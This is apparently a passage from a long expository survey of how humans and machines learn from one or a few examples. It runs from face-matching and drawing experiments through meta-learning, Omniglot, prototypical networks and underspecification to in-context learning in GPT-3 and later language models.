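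Faces are a harder case, because two photographs of one person can differ more than photographs of two people. In 1999 Vicki Bruce and colleagues gave people a good-quality picture of a man and asked them to pick him out of ten photographs, if he was there. All the pictures were in view together, so people didn't need to remember the face. They were wrong about 30% of the time, whether or not the man was among the ten. Error rates can reach 20% even when the photographs have the same lighting, expression and pose, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*.

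Practice at work does not seem to improve face matching. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 passport officers in Sydney. Student volunteers came to the officers' desks, and the officers compared each one with a photograph on a laptop, which showed either that student or another who looked similar. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the false ones. The conditions were easier than at a real counter, because the photographs were only days old and each impostor came from a pool of 17 people of the same sex. The officers averaged more than eight years in the job, but those with longer service did no better. On a standard test of face matching, officers scored 79% and the general public 81%, a difference that could be chance. Some individuals made no mistakes, while others scored below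 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%.

The same failure appears when software narrows the search. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports tests that used real passport photographs and a commercial program's lists of possible matches. Untrained people made mistakes on more than half of the lists, and passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day did no better.

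White and colleagues suggest that officers do not improve because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. They also note that people are extremely accurate with faces they know. This is consistent with a difference between objects and faces. The images of different objects change in much the same way when the objects move, so a person can apply old knowledge to a new object. But a face changes with age, camera and expression in ways that are partly peculiar to that face, and one photograph contains little information about them.

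### Categories with no right answer

In some experiments on one-shot learning, the researchers never define the category, so there is no correct answer to mark people against. Tiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, showed 17 people eight unfamiliar shapes, one at a time, and asked them to draw new objects of the same category that were not copies. Each person made 12 drawings for each shape, 1,632 in all. Another group then tried to match a sample of the drawings to the eight original shapes. They matched 86% correctly, where guessing would have given 12.5%, and 79% even for the drawings least like the originals.

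When a third group compared some of the drawings with deliberate copies, they picked out the copy 95% of the time, so the drawings were more than careless copies. The people drawing tended to keep the most distinctive parts of a shape and vary the size and position of the rest. When the researchers swapped the distinctive parts of two shapes, the shapes appeared to swap categories.

Tiedemann and colleagues conclude that people infer a generative model from one example, meaning an internal account of how members of the category come about, which they can use to imagine new members. The drawings show that people can produce such variants on request, but they don't show whether people also use this ability to recognise things. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024), a review by scientists from both sides of that debate, Peters, DiCarlo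 and colleagues accept that the human visual system can generate images of its own, but leave open whether this ability is essential to seeing.

The sorting experiment measures agreement between the people who drew and the people who sorted. Both groups had the same inductive bias about which features of a shape matter, and they could not have learned it from the original shape. If people with a different bias had done the drawing, the sorters would have marked them wrong, even though the evidence was the same.

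Agreement is also the main evidence that people can learn more categories than they have examples, which researchers call less-than-one-shot learning. In *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?*, Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) showed 70 adults two stick-figure dinosaurs and asked them to sort others into three species. The participants first read that a long and expensive DNA analysis had shown that the two dinosaurs descended from three unknown species, and that comparing a new fossil with them might reveal its closest relative. They also saw the percentage of each dinosaur's genes that came from each species.

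In one version, dinosaur 1 was half species 2 and half species 3, and dinosaur 2 was half species 1 and half species 3. If dinosaurs that look alike have similar genes, a fossil that looks halfway between the two should be 25% species 1, 25% species 2 and 50% species 3. Species 3 is therefore the best guess, even though no pure member of it was shown. People who saw the same percentages gave the same answer 68% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But in two of the 14 versions, their answers did not reliably depend on what the new dinosaur looked like.

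The participants had only two examples, but each label contained two independent numbers, since its three percentages had to add up to 100. That gave them four numbers to work with, along with a story about how looks and genes were connected.

In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues replaced the percentages with simple words. Participants had to learn eight made-up words from four drawings of aliens. Each word named a feature, such as a round body or a dashed antenna. After two practice trials that taught them to compare and contrast, participants read, for each word, that a "local expert" had pointed at certain aliens and said it. They then wrote down what they thought the word meant.

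Four aliens allow 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 patterns of pointing. A learner who considers only the eight features and their opposites has 16 candidate meanings for each word, and the researchers designed the aliens so that each candidate matched exactly one pattern. Each of the eight words gets a yes or no for each alien, so the learner receives 32 labels from only four examples. The eight features can also combine in 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways, which is the large number of concepts in the title. Someone who knows the eight words can describe all 256 aliens without learning anything more.

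On average, participants worked out 65% of the words. Trained participants later labelled 40% of new aliens correctly on all eight features, compared with 20% for a group that saw only the four aliens with their full descriptions. Guessing would succeed about once in 256 attempts. The word "yolm" applied to all four aliens, so participants had no alien without it for comparison, but 23 of the 48 trained participants still found its meaning. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that these people assumed "yolm" was the same sort of word as the others.

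The design works only for people who assume that a word refers to a single feature. The word "brin" meant a dashed top antenna, which only the fourth alien had. That alien was also the only one whose body was both round and solid, so the pointing is equally consistent with "brin" meaning "round and solid". To choose the antenna, a learner needs a bias towards simple features, which human learners and human designers usually share.

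### Learning a rule from one puzzle

Most adults have the background knowledge they need to learn words and shapes, so an abstract rule is a better test of differences between people. Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, taught one Sudoku technique to 271 adults with no experience of the puzzle. In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The technique was to find a digit that can go in only one cell of a given row or column.

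Each person completed a tutorial on a single puzzle, which did not state the general rule. They then worked on 25 practice puzzles and got an explanation after every mistake. In all the practice puzzles, the answer was in the same cell as in the tutorial, and the correct digit came from the same set of four. The 64 test puzzles changed the digits, the position of the cell, or whether the technique applied to a row or a column.

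Only 88 of the 271, about a third, learned the technique by the end of practice. Most of the others had noticed that two digits appeared three times in every puzzle and picked one of those two, which gave the right answer half the time. A few of them learned it later. Nam and McClelland estimate that 35% of the 88 knew the technique from the first practice puzzle and 94% by the tenth. They also generalised well. New digits made no difference. Switching between rows and columns at first slowed them from about 20 to 24 seconds and slightly reduced their accuracy, but the effect wore off during the test.

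School mathematics was the clearest difference between those who succeeded and those who did not. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland found that none of the 40 people who had taken neither algebra nor geometry at high school learned the technique. This is a correlation based on self-reported schooling, and people who take these courses may differ in other ways. But algebra does train people to treat a particular number as a stand-in for any number, which they need to do to carry a rule from one puzzle to the next.

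The same report compares people with a neural network built for Sudoku. Its designers had built in the assumption that all positions in the grid work alike, but not that all digits do. The network needed 300 different practice puzzles to match the successful people. It then solved puzzles with new positions almost perfectly, but none with new digits. When Nam and McClelland also built in the assumption about digits, the network generalised to new digits and needed only 25 puzzles, a twelfth as many, although it had to go over them many times.

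### Taking the prior knowledge away

Experimenters cannot remove what a person knows, but they can make it useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this with a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, collects a key and reaches a door. Players had no instructions except to finish quickly. The researchers then changed the game's appearance or controls, and left the layout, the goal and the shortest route as they were. A different group of 120 people played each version:

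| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Left and right, and up and down, exchanged on the keyboard | about 3 minutes |
| Whole game turned on its side, so that things fell sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looked much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
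| Pictures misled, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space was disguised, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks stood among many identical-looking decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual cues about objects masked at once | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 players did. In the last version, players' characters died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and their movements looked almost random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 because so many players gave up, and the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty for the same reason.

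To test whether the altered screens were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave smaller versions of the game to a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards. The program took about as long with plain blocks, decoys or disguised platforms as with the original, so these changes had not made the game harder for a learner without human knowledge. It took nearly twice as long when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its neural network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image and so is itself biased towards treating similar-looking things alike.

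In an earlier comparison on a smaller game, the program needed about four million actions with either set of pictures. People needed about 3,000 with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. Even with the unfamiliar pictures, people needed hundreds of times fewer actions than the program, but that version removed only some of the cues. In the 20-minute version of the larger game, too, things still fell downwards and the left arrow moved the character left.

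The cues that mattered most were general: distinct objects are worth investigating, and things that look the same behave the same. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants show a notion of objects by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, well before they can recognise particular objects quickly. They suggest that the earlier a child acquires such knowledge, the more an adult relies on it. One game is weak evidence for such a broad pattern, and the experiment does not separate inherited knowledge from learned knowledge.

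Prior knowledge can also make people do worse than chance. In another game by the same researchers, players could see a robot and a princess but not several hidden rewards. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

How quickly people learn therefore depends on both the person and the task. People need few examples when they already have a short list of candidate rules that includes the right one, as children did with a new colour word and adults did with a familiar kind of game. Without the cues that suggest those rules, similar adults need ten times as long. People who lack the background for a rule may not find it even after 25 puzzles with explanations, and people with years of practice on strangers' faces still cannot reliably tell from one photograph how a stranger will look in the next.

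## Machines built to learn from one example (1996 to 2020)

In the mid-1990s some computer scientists began to build programs that learned an inductive bias, as Mitchell had suggested, by working through earlier tasks of the same kind. From 1996 to 2020 this idea, called "learning to learn" or "meta-learning", was the main one behind attempts to make machines learn from one example.

### Is the next task easier than the first?

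Sebastian Thrun's 1996 paper *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* tested the idea on camera images of seven objects. A program had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one image of each. Some versions also had 100 images of each of the five other objects (a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a can and a book). Thrun used pairs of these images to train a neural network to recognise whether two images showed the same object, whatever the object was. The program then used the network to compare each new image with its one image of the shoe.

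The methods that had only the two images classified about 60% of new images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the four methods that also used images of the other objects, three got about 75% and one got 62%. With 20 examples the gap nearly closed, with an ordinary network reaching 88% and the best method that used the extra images reaching 91%.

The hundred images of a hammer show how an object's appearance changes with angle and light, and that knowledge carries over to a new object, as it does for people. The experiment had only one pair of objects to tell apart, and the benefit depends on the earlier tasks being related to the new one. Thrun and O'Sullivan (1996) warned that unrelated tasks could mislead a learner, and proposed a program that sorts its earlier tasks into clusters and uses only the cluster closest to the new task.

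Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, published in 2000, put the idea into mathematics. In ordinary learning theory, examples are random draws from a distribution. Baxter added a second level, an "environment" from which whole tasks are random draws. The learner gets examples from *n* tasks and uses them to choose a hypothesis class that contains a good hypothesis for each. For neural networks that learn a set of features to use in every task, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed per task is at most of the order of

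*a* + *b*/*n*

where *a* is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and *b* measures how complex the possible sets of features are. The tasks share the cost of finding the features, but each pays its own cost *a*. If *a* is 10, *b* is 1,000 and we ignore constant factors, the numbers are:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
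| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 |

As the number of tasks grows, the examples needed per task fall towards 10 but never below it, while the total rises. The features will probably also suit a new task if there were on the order of *b* earlier tasks, here about 1,000. By then the learner has used thousands of examples, though it needs only about ten for the next task.

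Baxter used handwriting as an illustration. A step that removes small rotations from an image helps with every character, so a learner can acquire it from some characters and use it on others. Baxter reports an experiment in which a program used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of distance between images, then successfully applied it, unchanged, to 2,600 others.

The theorem assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones. This is Hume's principle of uniformity applied to tasks, and no number of tasks can establish it. Within that limit, Thrun's answer has held up well. Pretraining, the basis of today's large models, relies on the same effect. It trains a network on a large, general body of data before giving it a particular task.

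### One photograph and a prior from three categories

In *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2006), Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona expressed knowledge from earlier categories as an explicit prior. Their program finds about 20 conspicuous patches in a photograph and describes a category as four parts, each with a typical appearance, in a typical arrangement. This description has 107 adjustable numbers (parameters), and many different settings of them fit any single photograph.

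To choose among the settings, the researchers first trained the program in the ordinary way on three other categories, which for motorbikes were faces, aeroplanes and spotted cats. Ten models of each category gave 30 settings of the parameters, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to them. This distribution, called the prior, favours settings typical of real objects. The program then updates the prior with one photograph, using Bayes' rule. It judges a new picture by averaging over all the settings that remain plausible, rather than using only the best one.

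With one photograph of a face, the program could tell pictures with faces from pictures without them with 82% accuracy. With the prior alone, it scored 50%, the same as guessing. The older method, which used no prior, could not produce a model from a single photograph. A third method used the same prior but picked the single best setting instead of averaging over settings. It did worse than the program, so the prior was not the only reason for the improvement.

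A test with artificial shapes showed roughly how much a good prior helps. The program had to learn a triangular arrangement of parts. When its prior favoured triangles, a method without a prior needed more than 100 examples to match it. When its prior favoured squares or trapeziums, the method without a prior needed fewer than 30.

The gain on real photographs was modest. Choosing among 101 categories, the program was right 10.4% of the time after three examples of each and 17.7% after fifteen, compared with about 1% for guessing. By fifteen examples, the method without a prior detected single categories about as well as the method with one. Fei-Fei and colleagues thought this was most likely because a prior from three categories was too simple, and they called their program "just a toy". Neural networks have since replaced hand-designed parts of this kind, and they get their prior from far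 more than three categories.

### Characters as pen movements

Handwriting became the standard test of one-shot learning because of Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty people drew each character online, and the collection includes a recording of the pen's movements as well as the finished image. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used it to compare people with a model called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). The model treats a character as a small program for drawing it. To invent a character, BPL goes through these steps:

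1. It chooses a number of strokes, using the frequencies in its background alphabets. A stroke lasts from the moment the pen touches the paper until it lifts.
2. It builds each stroke from short movements, which it picks from a library of 1,250 that it extracted from the background drawings. The choice of each movement depends on the one before.
3. It chooses a relation that determines where each stroke begins. From the background drawings, the researchers estimated that 50% of strokes begin somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% at the end of one, 5% at the start of one and 34% independently of the others.
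4. It runs the program to make one drawing, with small random changes in the shape, size and position of the strokes, and then converts the pen's path into ink.

The first three steps define the character, and the fourth produces a particular drawing of it. The model therefore has separate probabilities for what characters are like and for how much two drawings of the same character differ.

To learn a character from one image, BPL works backwards. It thins the ink to a skeleton, tries up to 150 routes that a pen could have taken over it, and keeps the five most probable programs. It can then score a new image against the character. It leaves the strokes and relations of each of the five programs as they are, adjusts only the details that vary between drawings, and calculates how probable the new image is:

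score = log P(new image | image of the known character)

The logarithm is negative, and the score nearest zero is the best match. In an example from the paper, an image of the same character scored −646, while images of two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794. Matching those two requires changes to the strokes that the model considers very improbable, or leaves some of the ink unexplained. BPL also fits programs for the new image to the old one, because its search is approximate and combining the scores from both directions worked better.

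In the main test, a person or program saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. None of the test alphabets was in the background data. Where the table gives two error rates, they are for two different sets of five alphabets:

| Learner | Background data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
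| People | their own reading and drawing | 4.5% |
| BPL | 30 alphabets, with pen recordings | 3.3% |
| BPL | 5 alphabets, with pen recordings | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network | 30 alphabets, plus distorted copies | 8.0% |
| Ordinary image network | 30 alphabets | 13.5% |
| Ordinary image network | 5 alphabets | 24.0% and 22.3% |

The Siamese network learned to judge whether two images showed the same character, much as Thrun's network had done with objects. The human figure comes from 40 people who answered quickly online with no reward for accuracy, so people who took more care would probably do better.

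BPL did as well as people after one example of a new character, but it had already learned from 964 background characters and the pen movements used to draw them, while the networks had only images. The researchers had also built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, that strokes consist of smaller movements, and that strokes begin in certain positions relative to one another. Because of this built-in knowledge, BPL's performance fell only slightly when its background data was cut from 30 alphabets to five.

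Lake and colleagues removed parts of the model to see which of this knowledge mattered. The error rate was 14.0% for a version that had to draw every character as one continuous curve, and 11.0% for a version with poor estimates of how much drawings of one character vary. It was only 3.5%, hardly worse than the full model's, for a version with no learned preference for particular strokes, positions or relations. For recognising a character from one drawing, knowing how drawings of the same character vary mattered more than knowing which strokes are common.

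The common strokes mattered more when BPL had to invent characters. In one task, people and BPL each drew new examples of a character after seeing it once, and judges tried to pick out the machine's drawings. The judges were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In another task, BPL invented new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, and judges were right 49% of the time. That rose to 69% when BPL worked without the learned preferences.

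### Prototypical networks

Neural networks for one-shot learning improved quickly after 2015, mainly because researchers changed how they trained them. They stopped training a network on one large classification problem and gave it thousands of small ones instead, each a rehearsal of the final test. Such a rehearsal is an "episode". Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed a particularly simple method of this kind. It has three steps:

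1. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, its features, which are the coordinates of a point. For Omniglot there are 64 numbers.
2. For each category, the method averages the points of the available examples. The average is the category's prototype.
3. For a new image, the method measures the squared distance *d* to each prototype. The probability of a category is *e*<sup>−*d*</sup> for that category, divided by the sum of *e*<sup>−*d*</sup> over all the categories.

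Suppose the network represents each image with only two numbers, and category A's only example is at (1, 1) and category B's is at (4, 4). A new image is at (3, 2). Its squared distance from A is 2² + 1² = 5, and from B it is 1² + 2² = 5, so the method gives each category a probability of 50%. Suppose each category then gets a second example, at (3, 1) for A and at (6, 4) for B. The prototypes move to (2, 1) and (5, 4), and the squared distances become 2 and 8. The probability of A is now *e*<sup>−2</sup> / (*e*<sup>−2</sup> + *e*<sup>−8</sup>), which is 99.8%.

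The network does not learn in the usual sense during this calculation, because its weights stay the same. It learned those weights earlier, in the episodes. In each Omniglot episode, the network received one example of each of 60 background characters and classified further drawings of them. Training then adjusted its weights to make the right answers more probable. A successful network places drawings of the same character close together, even for characters that were not in its training data. This way of placing drawings is the method's inductive bias, and the single example only shows where its character lies.

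Snell and colleagues reported a 4.0% error rate on a 20-way Omniglot test, similar to the human level, but their test mixed characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. Their network also had 4,800 background classes, made by counting each of 1,200 characters as a separate class in each of four rotations. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, retrained the method and gave it the original test. Its error rate was 13.7% with the original 30 background alphabets and 6.0% with rotated characters added. With only five alphabets, its error rate was about 30%, while BPL's stayed near 4%.

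The same progress report gives 1.5% error as the best network result of the time on the original test. That network compared two images repeatedly and was trained on both rotated characters and randomly distorted images. By 2019, then, a network could beat both people and BPL at this task, but it needed much more background data. Lake and colleagues argued that a fair test of human-like learning should use about five alphabets as background data, since most people know only one or a few, and that a single model should also be able to draw and invent characters.

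Researchers soon closed the gap in classification. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes a network that compares the parts of two images and how those parts relate. The network passed the human level on the original test without any distorted or rotated training images, but like BPL, it relied on a stronger built-in bias. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) wrote in *OmniPrint* that recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot, and they created a harder set of printed characters to replace it. Recognising one character among 20 is still much easier than reading, and *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) finds that programs for reading text in images still struggle beyond a handful of scripts.

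### Simple features catch up

Photographs were a harder test than characters. A common test, miniImageNet, has 100 categories of small colour photographs, 64 for training and 20 for the final test. A program gets one example of each of five new categories and must assign other pictures to those categories, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Snell and colleagues reached 49.4% with one example of each category and 68.2% with five. Many specialised methods followed, and by 2018 their scores were rising steadily.

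Two papers then changed many researchers' minds about where the improvement in few-shot learning came from. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared the specialised methods with a plain one, which trained an ordinary classifier on the background categories, kept its features, and fitted a new final layer to the few examples. When all the methods used the same larger networks, the differences between them shrank, and a slightly modified version of the plain method was competitive with the best. The paper also trained the methods on miniImageNet and tested them on telling bird species apart from five examples of each. The plain method was 65.6% accurate, prototypical networks 62.0%, and a method that trains a network to adjust quickly to new tasks 51.3%.

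In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020), Yonglong Tian and colleagues trained one network on all the background categories together, without episodes, and fitted a simple linear classifier to its features for each new task. This gave 62.0% accuracy on miniImageNet with one example per category, about the same as the best specialised method with a similar network. Much of the improvement from 49.4% in 2017 therefore came from bigger networks and better features. Also in 2020, the language model GPT-3 performed new tasks from a few examples in its input, without training in episodes.

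Better features raised the scores much further. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported about 95% accuracy on miniImageNet with one example per category. The network had first trained on more than a million unlabelled photographs, including pictures of the test categories. Because it had already seen many members of each category, it had less to learn from the single labelled example than networks did in 2017.

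The same dependence on background data appears when the kind of image changes. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) combined ten collections of images, including photographs, drawings, Omniglot characters and traffic signs. A prototypical network trained only on photographs classified about 60% of new Omniglot characters correctly. When its training also included seven other collections, among them Omniglot characters from other alphabets, it got about 80% right. However, its score on traffic signs, which were in neither training set, stayed just under 50%.

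A simple method did better on the traffic signs, getting about two thirds right. It trained a network only on photographs, then adjusted the whole network to the few new examples. The result agrees with the theorems on distribution shift, since this method learned from the few labelled signs, while the prototypical network only placed them among features it already had. Larger pretrained networks have improved on all these scores since 2020, but the comparisons still show what a few examples can and cannot correct.

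### Equal test scores, different rules

If features supply most of the information in few-shot learning, it matters whether the background data determine those features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this for several kinds of network in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They checked that all the copies scored equally well on ordinary test data, then gave them "stress tests", sets of cases that differed from the training data in a particular way.

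Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, too little to choose between them. On pixelated photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers found the same pattern in medical images, language and patients' records. In one medical case, networks that did equally well on retinal photographs from familiar cameras differed in how well they did on those from a new type of camera.

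The ordinary test could not reveal these differences, just as no test in the traveller's valley could separate "this species" from "four-legged things". For example, fine texture and overall shape may indicate the same answer for every picture from the source of the training data, but pixelation removes the texture. The random seed, which contains no information about the world, had determined which rule each copy learned.

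D'Amour and colleagues also use a model of an epidemic to explain the problem. In the standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at a rate equal to the rate of transmission minus the rate of recovery. Suppose early data show growth of 0.2 per day. Transmission of 0.3 and recovery of 0.1 fit these data, and so do transmission of 0.5 and recovery of 0.3. Both versions predict the next few days equally well, so they would score the same on held-back early data. But in the first version each case initially leads to three others and 30% of the population is infected at the peak, while in the second each leads to fewer than two and the peak is 9%. A doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious could choose between them.

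The example also shows that information that differs in kind from the training data can help. More early case counts would not separate the two versions, and more ordinary photographs may likewise not determine which rules an image network learns. A stress test can supply the missing information if someone knows which difference to test. This is as true of the networks of 2026 as of those of 2020, because it depends on where the test cases come from and not on how good the network is. Newer networks may vary less on a given stress test, but researchers have to measure this in each case.

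### When one example is enough

In *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (2021), Ivan Tyukin, Alexander Gorban and colleagues asked why few-shot learning works as well as it does. In the worst case, rules that compare a weighted sum of many measurements with a cutoff need hundreds of examples. Yet programs that apply such rules to a network's features learn new categories from one or a few examples. Tyukin and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains this.

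A simplified calculation conveys the idea. Let every image be a point inside a ball, and let the images that a network already knows be spread evenly through it. One example of a new category arrives. The learner draws a line from the centre of the ball towards the example and makes a flat cut at right angles to it, halfway to the edge. Everything beyond the cut counts as the new category. The known images beyond the cut are mistakes, and their share of the total depends on the number of dimensions:

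| Dimensions | Known images on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 20% |
| 10 | about 4% |
| 100 | fewer than 3 in 10 million |

In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to any given flat slice through the centre, so a cut some distance from the centre leaves very little volume beyond it. One example is therefore enough to separate the new category from almost everything the network learned before.

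Further members of the new category must also fall on the right side of the cut. They usually will if the network places them in a cluster whose centre is far enough from the centre of the ball. In many dimensions, the differences between members of such a cluster are usually almost at right angles to one another and almost parallel to the cut, so they rarely put a member on the wrong side.

These conditions take the place of the prior used in other methods. First, the features must vary in many directions. If a network gives each image 100 numbers but all the points lie near one flat plane, the calculation for two dimensions applies, and 20% of the known images are on the wrong side. Second, the known images must not be concentrated where the new category lies. A new bird species breaks this condition if the known images include many similar birds, and a traffic sign may break it if the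 network has trained only on photographs and places all signs close together. Third, the network must place members of the new category near one another, which it can do only if earlier training gave it suitable features.

The theory therefore does not conflict with the worst-case result, because these conditions exclude the distributions that produce it. *Towards a mathematical understanding of learning from few examples* (2022) extends the analysis to features that are nonlinear functions of the original data. The theorems remain valid, but whether a particular network's features meet the conditions for a particular new category has to be tested, and the few examples themselves provide little evidence about it. For example, a learner with one picture of a new bird can draw the same boundary whether or not a hundred similar species lie just beyond it.

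## Language models that learn from examples in their input (2020 to 2026)

A language model is a neural network pretrained on a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Until 2020, people who wanted such a model to do a particular task usually had to train it further on thousands of examples, a step called fine-tuning. GPT-3 could often do a task after being given only a few examples in its input. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

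### What GPT-3 did with a few examples

GPT-3 came from the American company OpenAI and had 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it in three ways. In the zero-shot test the input contained only an instruction, in the one-shot test it also contained one example, and in the few-shot test it contained as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. They gave the same tests to seven smaller versions of the model. These are some of the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

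| Parameters | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7% | 26.5% | 32.1% |
| 13 billion | 41.8% | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

The final score was higher than that of the best fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. Across 42 tests, scores rose faster with model size when the model saw a few examples than when it saw none. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called this "surprising behavior" and noted that GPT-2, a predecessor over 100 times smaller, mostly lacked it. The surprise was reasonable because earlier one-shot learners had practised on thousands of small learning problems, whereas GPT-3 had only practised predicting text. Even with examples, though, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

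The 64 examples raised the TriviaQA score by only seven points. They could show what a question and an answer look like, but they did not contain the answer to the next question, so the facts came from pretraining. Examples mattered much more in a set of word puzzles that Brown and colleagues invented:

| Puzzle | Distorted word | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8% | 45% | 67% |
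| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt | 9% | 26% | 40% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab | 4% | 22% | 38% |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3 could rarely solve these word-unscrambling puzzles from an instruction alone. Brown and colleagues concluded that it did appear to learn them from examples in its input, since the puzzles were unlikely to occur in its training text, although they could not confirm that they were absent. GPT-3 still needed the English vocabulary it had learned in pretraining to turn "opoepnnt" into "opponent".

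"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) left open how much of few-shot learning is new learning and how much is recognition of a familiar task. It suggested that the answer probably varies by task, with translation relying mostly on recognition and invented puzzles mostly on new learning.

### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, modelled in-context learning mathematically as a form of recognition. In their account, every document in the training text has a hidden "concept" that governs how it continues. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. Given the input "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the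 model identifies the concept by the same inference and predicts "Polish".

The concepts are the model's hypotheses, and their frequency in the training text is its prior. The model's prediction is an average over concepts:

P(output | input) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, input) × P(concept | input)

As in the number game, the evidence from each example multiplies. If the examples are on average less probable under every wrong concept than under the right one, the probabilities of the wrong concepts shrink exponentially as examples are added, and the probability of the right concept approaches 1. Prompts of this kind are unlike ordinary text, because biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if each example provides more evidence about the concept than this odd format removes.

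A few examples can suffice because choosing from a list takes little information. If a model can do 1,000 tasks, all equally likely, picking one takes log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 10 bits. Three well-chosen examples are enough if each rules out nine tenths of the remaining tasks, leaving 100, then 10, then 1. Slightly more are needed if the examples are chosen at random. If the right task always gives the observed answer and each wrong task gives it with probability 0.1, the right task's probability is 50% after three examples, 91% after four and 99% after five. Yes-or-no answers, as with the oats, would require at least ten examples.

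Performing a task can require far more information than identifying which task is meant. Suppose the task is to name a country's capital. Someone who knew no geography and had shuffled lists of the 195 countries and their capitals would need about 1,200 bits to pair them all correctly. Three examples give only three of the pairs, so a model that answers correctly for the other 192 countries learned those pairs in pretraining.

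A related result, described in the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), is that an ideal predictor's error is at most log(*N*)/τ, where *N* is the number of known components and τ is the length of the input. Increasing *N* from 1,000 to a million only doubles this limit.

Examples help a model identify the intended task only if other possible tasks would give different answers. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the examples Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, followed by USA. Both "capital" and "largest city" fit, so the examples don't change the odds between them, and the answer could be Washington or New York. Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul rule out "capital". In one of their tests, models had to name a sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, got 20% right with eight examples that fitted several possible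 rules and 60% with eight that pointed to one rule.

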